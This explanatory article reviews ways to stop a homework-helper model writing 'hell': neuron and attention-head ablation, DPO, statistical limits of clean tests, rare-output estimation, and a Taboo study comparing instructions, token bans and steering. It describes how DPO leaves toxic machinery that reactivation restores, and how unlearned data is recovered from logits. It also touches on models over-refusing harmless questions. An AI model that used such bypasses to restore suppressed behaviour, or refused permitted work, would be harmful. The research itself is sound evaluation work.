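The best evidence for something like a node comes from the feed-forward layers. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described these layers as key–value memories. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the running total:

layer output = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the current running total, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and the function f stays close to zero for negative inputs. Adding mᵢvᵢ directly changes a token's logit by mᵢ(vᵢ · u), where u is the token's output vector. The product vᵢ · u is the same in every context, so researchers can rank the vocabulary by it to see which tokens a neuron promotes.

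Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this method to look for curse words in GPT-2 Medium, which has 98,304 such neurons. They trained a probe that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy, then picked out the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. One of them, in layer 19, promoted "shit" most strongly, followed by several other rude words, then "garbage" and "trash". Another promoted insults such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

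Subtracting a multiple of the layer-19 vector from the model's state near the output changed which tokens the model was most likely to produce. After the prompt "Holy", the unmodified model's five most likely tokens were "shit", "crap", "cow", "hell" and the f-word. With the subtraction, they were "Cow", "Grail", "cow", an exclamation mark and "Cross". On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

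A single vector therefore affects how readily the model produces "hell", but it is not a node for that word alone, because it promotes a whole family of words, some of them harmless. Subtracting the vector also does more than switch the neuron off, since it pushes the model away from those words even where the neuron was inactive.

The five-token example shows why switching off a shared neuron may lower a word's probability less than expected. Suppose a neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of " hell" and 1.0 to that of " heck", and switching it off changes nothing else. The probability of " hell" then falls from 0.70 to 0.41. If the neuron had promoted only " hell", the probability would have fallen to 0.34, because the logit of " heck" would have stayed the same.

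### What DPO does to those neurons

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208, and "hell" again dropped out of the five most likely tokens after "Holy". Yet the parameters had barely changed, and each set, including the curse-word vectors, had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original version.

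The training changed how often those vectors were used. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the running total, so it matched the keys of the toxic neurons less closely. When Lee and colleagues made those neurons easier to activate, the toxic text returned. This supports the earlier claim that such training bypasses the machinery for toxic text and leaves it in place.

That account suggests that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few identifiable neurons. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in four models. In each original model, they set the activity of the toxic neurons to the average level those neurons had after DPO, changing nothing else. If those neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO.

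One group of neurons was chosen because their value vectors clearly promote toxic tokens, and the other because they were the 256 neurons closest to the probe's direction.

| Model | Neurons that promote toxic tokens | Share of DPO's effect | Share for the 256 closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
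| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

The original explanation works best for GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, but even there it accounts for only about a quarter of the effect. Most of the remainder came from small changes across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of these neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed more. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity, it fell more than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma.

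They also got a similar result without DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the activity of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as after DPO, although the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

These percentages describe how DPO works, so a neuron that contributes a great deal to a curse word could still have a low share in the table if DPO left it unchanged. The results also concern toxicity, which is much broader than one word. But given these results, an engineer is unlikely to be able to reproduce the effect of training by switching off a short list of neurons.

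Some neurons also make a curse word less likely when they are active. Yang and colleagues found one in layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose value vector points away from several forms of the f-word. An engineer who switched off every neuron strongly connected to curse words would therefore switch off some that suppress them.

### Attention heads and swearing

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its production of swear words by 80 per cent. Average scores on four general tests fell by only half a percentage point.

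Their method avoids testing the heads one at a time. In each run, the program switches off a random set of heads and counts the swear words in the model's replies. It then fits

count = baseline + Σⱼ sⱼ xⱼ + error

where sⱼ is 1 if head j was off and 0 if it was on, and xⱼ is the estimated effect of switching it off. The fitting procedure, called lasso, favours solutions in which most of the xⱼ are zero. This relies on two assumptions: that only a few heads matter, and that their effects roughly add up. For swearing in Llama-3.1-8B, the program used 200 runs with about ten heads off in each, so it switched off each head only about twice.

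The results varied widely across the six models. The table gives the average over three repetitions, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The count for the intact model is always 100, so a fall of 80 means 80 per cent fewer swear words.

| Model | Change in swear words | Change in general test scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −80.0 ± 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −36.0 ± 16.0 | −1.2 |
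| Llama-3.2-1B | −73.0 ± 25.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −32.6 ± 30.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −61.2 ± 29.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −21.8 ± 7.2 | −0.1 |

Swearing doesn't follow the pattern that Bair and colleagues suggest, in which larger models localise their abilities more. The effect was smaller in the 3-billion-parameter Llama than in the 1-billion one, and smaller in the largest Qwen than in the middle one.

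In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head in layer 11 accounts for most of the effect. Switching off that head alone cut swearing by 81.8 per cent in one set of results. The reduction was 75.0 per cent with two heads off, 95.3 per cent with four, and 85.4 per cent with five. Switching off more heads should not bring swearing back, so these differences are probably noise. But the four search methods in the comparison all ranked that head first, which is unlikely to be chance.

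It is less clear what the head does. All 12 test prompts asked for swear words, such as "What swear words should I prevent my son from using?" and requests for lists of words to filter out of a website. The models were all instruction-tuned, and such models often decline these requests or print asterisks. Switching off the head could have lowered the count either by making the models more likely to refuse or censor, or by removing their ability to swear. Nobody counted swear words in ordinary stories or conversations, where a homework helper would be most likely to produce one by accident.

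The test has other weaknesses. The program had already used about half of the 12 prompts to find the heads. Bair and colleagues also switched off five random heads as a comparison, but reported the effect on eight other tests and not on swearing. The count can also change a lot for unrelated reasons. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off a head that the model relies on for multiple-choice questions raised the count by 39.8 per cent.

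The general tests cover common sense, reading, science and general knowledge, so they would not show whether the model can still discuss an insult with an upset pupil, an ability that matters to the company.

Other heads are clearly shared between tasks. With one head in layer 1 switched off, Llama-3.1-8B got every arithmetic question in one test wrong and lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems, but the number of swear words hardly changed. The heads that matter for a task also aren't enough to perform it, because the models did badly when Bair and colleagues kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

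### Small groups of neurons

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, looked for neurons that work together before asking what those neurons do. Researchers who start with swearing instead will tend to find whatever parts of the network respond to it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe Goodfire's approach in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*.

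The method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million pieces of text, the program estimates how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affects the most likely next token.
2. It keeps the five most important neurons in each layer and links any two that appear together more often than chance would predict.
3. It divides the resulting network of links into groups, which the researchers call communities.
4. On new text, it switches off a group to see whether the prediction changes, then keeps the group and switches off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers to see whether the prediction survives.

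The estimate in step 1 is the neuron's activity multiplied by the rate at which the log-probability of the top token changes with that activity. In step 4, the researchers used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted a prediction as disrupted if the divergence was 0.7 or more and preserved if it was 0.2 or less.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". Across 8,000 pieces of text ending in "an", switching off the group typically gave a divergence of 4.99 from the intact model's predictions, while switching off six random neurons changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that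 are important for a large share of all text, and switched off the other 86,000 or so in those layers, the typical divergence was 0.053.

So six neurons together come close to passing both tests for a node, but none of them does alone. Shilov and colleagues tried every subset on 100 examples, again with the other neurons in those layers switched off.

| Neurons kept from the group of six | Average divergence |
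|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the ones in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except the ones in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the six neurons' combined effect on its own, but switching it off makes almost no difference while the other five are on. An engineer who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered. Testing pairs would be better but much slower, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs.

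Some groups have less redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, switching off one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Some groups of neurons affect a single word. Two neurons in layer 29, for example, make the model less likely to write "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model gives "fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 when the two neurons are switched off. Of the groups that the researchers classified, 19.5 per cent suppress a particular word, and the neurons in them are mostly in the late layers. If Llama has a group like this for "hell", the engineer would have to strengthen it, because switching it off would make the model write "hell" more often.

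Other groups of neurons promote a word only in certain uses. One makes "each" more likely when the phrase "each other" is coming, but not elsewhere. It may therefore be possible to suppress "hell" in "What the hell" and keep it in a discussion of Dante, though the network may well use different neurons for "go to hell".

The groups explain only a minority of the model's predictions. For 10.3 per cent of new pieces of text, a group of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer. In a smaller version of the experiment, the figure was 9.9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent when the researchers randomly shuffled neurons between groups. If a group must account for at least twelve layers, the figure falls from 10.3 to 3.3 per cent, and even then the group explains only what those layers contribute to the prediction.

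The other nine-tenths may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups involved. It uses only the last position in the text, and it needs many examples of a behaviour to find the neurons behind it. Most of the text came from Wikipedia and from educational and mathematical web pages, which probably contain few examples of "hell" as a swear word. A language model also labelled the groups, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

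These results have revived an argument about whether neurons are the right units to study. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, in which sets of neurons gave explanations as compact and accurate as sets of sparse-autoencoder features. They also describe a companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, which found similar evidence in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where short descriptions of neurons could predict when they would be strongly active. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, argues that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things actually respond to related patterns. If he is right, neurons are easier to interpret than the superposition account implies. But a neuron that responds to several related patterns is still a poor target for removing one word.

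### Is there a node for "hell"?

The token " hell" nearly has its own part of the network, because its output vector has no other purpose. Switching off that vector would not remove the word, because the model can still represent it and spell it with other tokens.

Part of the computation that makes the word likely happens in a few places in the network. A few neurons have strong effects on curse words, and one attention head in Llama-3.1-8B strongly affects whether the model lists them. But neurons that promote "shit" also promote "garbage", and if "hell" works like "an", several neurons promote it and can make up for one another's loss. An engineer therefore has to switch off enough neurons to have an effect, but not so many that other words are damaged.

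Ablation is therefore a worse choice for the homework company than the simpler methods. Removing the output vector does nothing that a token ban doesn't do, and a ban is easier to reverse. Ablating parts deeper in the network would take weeks of research on one model, and the company would have to repeat that research whenever it changed models.

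## Testing whether the word is gone and choosing a method

Suppose the engineers have added an instruction to the homework helper, collected 1,000 replies and found no "hell" in any of them. The company could make three different claims about this result:

- The word did not appear in the test. This needs only a record of the prompts, the settings, the number of replies and the way the program searched them.
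- The word's probability is low. This needs many replies, or probabilities read directly from the model, and prompts like the ones children will type.
- The model cannot produce the word. This needs a proof that covers every possible context, and a single reply containing the word refutes it.

### What a clean test proves

If each reply has a probability p of containing "hell", the chance that n independent replies are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

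(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean replies, the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 replies containing "hell" in every million. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

Doctors know this formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients.

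Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 59 per cent chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 2,995 prompts. If one method lets the word through in 1 per cent of replies and another in 0.5 per cent, engineers need about 3,700 prompts per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

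These figures assume that the replies are independent. If the 1,000 replies are 25 attempts at each of 40 prompts, they probably aren't, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. A common correction divides the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ measures how alike the results for one prompt are. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 replies are worth only about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1 per cent. Kaur treats this as an approximation.

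Published results often omit the details needed for this correction. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five replies per prompt, so the share of harmful replies could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

### Prompts that call for the word

If a model never says the word in a test on one set of prompts, that puts no upper limit on how often it will say the word on another set, unless there is some reason to think the model treats the two sets alike. For example, a thousand replies without the word to questions about fractions would be poor evidence about questions on Dante. Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions.

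The company therefore needs two tests. The first would use a sample of real homework questions to show how often children are likely to see the word. The second should use prompts that call for the word, because instructions to avoid a word fail most often when the prompt makes that word likely. These prompts could ask the helper to finish "It will be a cold day in", find a rhyme for "bell" or translate "Hölle".

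The engineers should give the same prompts to the untreated model as a control. Suppose it writes "hell" in half its replies to the second set (an invented figure). An ineffective treatment would then have a one in 1,024 chance of producing ten clean replies in a row. On ordinary questions, where the untreated model might write the word once in 10,000 replies, an ineffective treatment would produce 1,000 clean replies in a row about 90 per cent of the time.

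Even within one set, a few prompts can carry most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability, pᵢ, of producing the unwanted output. With one reply per prompt, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the word has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a reply to each of 999 prompts, and a 30 per cent chance for one other prompt (these figures are invented). A test with one reply per prompt would fail to find the word about 70 per cent of the time, yet a child who entered that last prompt would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing it.

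Jones and colleagues also found that the highest probabilities in a small test help to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of similar prompts. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it. Using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they predicted the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72 per cent of their predictions were within a factor of ten. These predictions are useful as a warning, but they are rough.

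Sampling only one reply per prompt can also put a prompt in the wrong group. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, and compared single replies with the majority result from 20 replies to the same prompt. The two differed for about 7.5 per cent of prompts.

### Testing with the settings that children get

Many tests of unlearning use greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) show how much these tests can miss. In one example, they asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland. With greedy choice, a model trained to forget the news story wrote an irrelevant sentence about debris. When they sampled 64 replies, at least one contained the right number, 669.

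They measured how often at least one of k replies gave away the answer. On a benchmark of questions about authors, the rate for one unlearning method, NPO, rose from 21 per cent with one reply to 75 per cent with 128. However, the rate for a model trained from scratch without the material also rose, from 17 to 62 per cent, so many of these leaks were probably lucky guesses. Guessing may also explain the bus answer, because a different model, trained without the news story, gave 669 in at least one of 64 replies.

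A child who reads "hell" sees the same word whether the model produced it from memory or by chance, so lucky guesses matter more to the homework company than they do in a test of forgetting. The engineers should therefore sample replies with the settings that children will get. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, raising top-p, which lets in less probable tokens, generally increased leaks more than raising the temperature did.

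### Reading the probabilities directly

Engineers who can see the model's probabilities can find cases that sampling misses. One run of the model on a given context gives the exact probability that " hell" comes next, even if it is one in a billion.

They can also add up this probability at every position in ordinary replies. The average sum per reply estimates how often the token appears. Suppose " hell" has a probability of one in ten million at each position (an invented figure). In 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens, the token would probably never appear, but the probabilities would add up to 0.1, or one occurrence per 10,000 replies. The estimate covers only the tokens the engineers include and the contexts that come up in those replies.

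A more thorough method treats all the possible replies to one prompt as a tree, with a branch for each next token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search such a tree in three steps:

1. The program picks the most probable reply that it has not yet resolved.
2. If that reply is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token.
3. If it is finished, the program checks it and adds its probability to either the clean total or the forbidden total.

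At any point, the true probability lies between two limits:

forbidden total ≤ P(forbidden reply) ≤ 1 − clean total

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-token exclamation, and the model gives "Heck" a probability of 0.95, "Goodness" 0.04 and "Hell" 0.0005. By checking these three replies, the program proves that the probability of "Hell" is between 0.0005 and 0.01. An engineer sampling replies would need about 2,000 on average to see it once.

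Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the probability of a bad reply was more than 10 per cent. With the same computing budget, their method proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did in a test of toxic text, and 1.2 times as many in a test of insecure code. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the sampling method also had to prove risk with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of distinct replies. An engineer willing to accept 95 per cent confidence could simply count the bad replies in a sample.

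The search took about two minutes per prompt for replies of at most 32 tokens. A homework answer of several hundred tokens has far too many branches to search. The company also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which it may not get if it rents the model.

All of these methods start from a known prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random prompt would make a chosen token the most probable one, when the answer was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero at such rates. One alternative is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution q that favours the token and corrects for the bias:

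estimate = average of [p(prompt) / q(prompt)] × hit

Here p is the prompt's original probability, and "hit" is 1 if the model chooses the token and 0 if not. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under q as it was originally, a hit on it counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. The method outperformed ordinary sampling on models with one to four layers.

It still has to find a prompt that produces the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that it often finds none for the rarest tokens and returns zero. They also note that a rival method, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity, tends to overestimate. The homework company should prefer an overestimate, which means some extra checking, to an underestimate that lets the word reach a child.

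### Claiming that the model cannot write it

No number of clean replies can prove that a model will never say the word, and softmax gives the word a probability above zero as long as the model's vocabulary can still spell it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models on three prompts and searched the replies for listed words. Ordinary sampling found none, but a tree search proved that the probability was above zero in nearly every setting, with lower bounds ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The sampling budget was only 1,000 tokens per setting, but even a far larger one would usually have missed probabilities this small. A company can reasonably ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁴, as long as it doesn't describe it as zero.

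Information a model no longer writes may also be easy to recover from its logits. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one unlearned model had apparently forgotten a set of postcodes. When the researchers restricted the model's output to tokens relevant to the missing information, they recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcodes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a decoder on each layer's activity for part of the forgotten material and tests it on the rest. It criticises multiple-choice tests because a small change in the ranking of a few tokens can make a model fail them.

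The homework company can still prove the narrower claim that its filter keeps every listed string off the screen, because an engineer can check the filter's code.

### Mistakes in counting

A clean result also depends on the program that searches the replies. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, researchers ask how thorough the search for them was, how many patients took part and for how long.

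If the program catches only a fraction s of the occurrences, the upper limit after a clean test rises to 3/(n × s). Suppose the company wants to count "hellish" and "h3ll", and the program catches only 60 per cent of all occurrences. The limit after 1,000 replies is then 0.5 per cent instead of 0.3. Engineers can estimate s by planting known forms in a set of replies and measuring the fraction the program finds.

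The opposite mistake is to search for the four letters anywhere, which also matches "hello" and "seashell". If one reply in 100 greets the child with "hello", the measured failure rate will be at least 1 per cent even if the word never appears. Someone should read the matches and a random sample of the replies without matches.

The result can change considerably depending on what counts as the word. Candussio and colleagues compared several blocking methods in a study of the game Taboo, and also asked people to play. Of the quick, spoken-style descriptions people gave, 97.4 per cent avoided the exact forbidden words, but only 82.1 per cent also avoided words with the same root. A company might see a similar gap if it counted "hellish" as a use of "hell".

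### Damage to other abilities

A model that wrote only gibberish would pass every test that checks whether it says "hell". Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test on hazardous biology, where a model trained with NPO leaked nothing in its free-form answers because they made no sense. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as an option to the multiple-choice questions, the model picked it more than 90 per cent of the time.

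General test scores can miss narrower damage, as in the study that switched off attention heads to reduce swearing. The engineers should compare the helper with the untreated model on tasks that depend on the word:

- quoting Sartre's line, or explaining it without the quotation if the ban has no exceptions;
- translating "Hölle" and "enfer";
- telling an insult from a question about Dante, and responding suitably to an upset pupil;
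- writing "hello", "shell" and "hellebore";
- answering harmless questions that merely look rude.

The last task resembles XSTest, a published set that includes 250 safe prompts for measuring how often a model refuses without good reason. The company also has to decide in advance which results count as damage. If the rule is that children must never see "hell", the company has accepted that the model will leave out a quotation containing the word, but a failure to understand the quotation still counts as damage.

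The engineers should also compare how often every other word appears before and after the change. Training can make an unexpected word more common, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and a search for "hell" alone would not reveal that the helper had started writing "heck" in every answer.

### Comparing the methods in a game of Taboo

Few studies compare an instruction, output blocks and changes inside the network on the same task. Candussio and colleagues did so with 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. Each card has a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words, usually the most obvious ones to use. They asked Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b for descriptions of up to 30 words and compared four methods with having no rule:

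- An instruction listed the forbidden words and also banned words with the same root.
- A token ban blocked every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related form, along with tokens that began with its stem.
- Backtracking let the model finish each word, then returned to its first token if the word was forbidden.
- Feature steering found the sparse-autoencoder feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the model's activity away from the average of those features. The prompt did not mention the forbidden words.

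The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed all the rules of the game.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Instruction | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Token ban | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Feature steering | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

In one place, the paper also gives 56.7 per cent for steering, apparently without counting the 1 per cent of descriptions that contained the target word.

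The two output blocks worked better than their scores suggest. With Gemma, neither block let through a forbidden word, and every remaining failure was a description that named the target word, which was not on the block list. The same mistake accounts for almost all the failures of gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, which named the target on 17.5 per cent of cards under either block. Adding the target to the list would have prevented these failures. Gemma's results under the two blocks differ by only four cards.

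Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b under every method, most of all with an instruction, but it didn't remove every mistake. According to the paper's text, the reasoning model broke the instruction only by using related forms of the forbidden words, but the results table shows the exact words on 1 per cent of cards. With reasoning and backtracking together, the model failed to finish within its token limit on 2.1 per cent of cards.

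A description also has to be good enough for another player to guess the word. Two language models acted as judges, and a description passed if the target's first token was among the judge's ten most likely tokens. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's descriptions that passed.

| Method | Gemma as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24.7 | 9.3 |
| Instruction | 11.3 | 3.6 |
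| Token ban | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Backtracking | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Feature steering | 21.1 | 5.7 |

Eight people also guessed the words from both models' descriptions. They were right for 24 of 63 descriptions (38 per cent) with the output blocks, 9 of 29 (31 per cent) with steering and 15 of 64 (23 per cent) with the instruction. These samples are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. By comparison, people guessed 85 to 95 per cent of the words that other people described.

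Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes a model overcautious, an output block forces it to produce a more precise paraphrase, and steering preserves the associations that make a description informative. A simpler explanation for the steering result is that more than 40 per cent of the descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form, which would help anyone guess the target.

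Steering also caused the most visible damage. One steered description of semolina was about a pimple, and about 45 per cent of the steered descriptions that people read switched out of Italian, compared with about 6 per cent under the output blocks and none under the instruction. Since the checking program looked for Italian words, switching to English may have raised the compliance score.

The harm from the token ban was less obvious. It blocked 469 tokens per card on average, and 2,171 on one card whose forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the". Backtracking left those words available.

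The study tested two fairly small models in one language. It used greedy choice, so it doesn't show how often a forbidden word would appear across many sampled replies. The model judges were poor at the game, and the study tested feature steering only on Gemma, at a single layer. Avoiding several of the most useful words in a 30-word description is also harder than avoiding "hell" in a chemistry answer. The ranking of the methods is therefore more useful to the homework company than the percentages.

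### Matching the method to the aim

The homework company mostly wants to stop a string from appearing on the screen, so its main method should be a filter on complete replies. Also instructing the model to avoid the string would reduce the number of retries. A novelist who is tired of a cliché needs something gentler, such as the backtracking sampler that removed clichés without lowering the quality of stories. A company that wants to avoid a whole subject, or to remove knowledge from a model, has a harder task.

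| Aim | Suitable methods | Main costs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never display a string | Filter on complete replies, with retries; backtracking as an addition | Delay; lost quotations and names; a list to maintain | The string reaches the screen, or readers see an unlisted spelling |
| Reduce a habit | Instruction; soft backtracking; training on pairs; correcting a reward that favours the word | Slower output or a round of training; some occurrences remain | The rate stays high in untested settings, or another word becomes a habit |
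| Avoid a subject | Instruction that names the category; training; a classifier that judges meaning | Refusals of harmless questions; extra computation; errors by the classifier | The word disappears but paraphrases of the subject continue |
| Remove an ability | Filtering the pretraining text; unlearning, with weaker evidence that it lasts | New pretraining or repeated training; damage to related knowledge | The ability returns after many samples, a reworded prompt or brief retraining |
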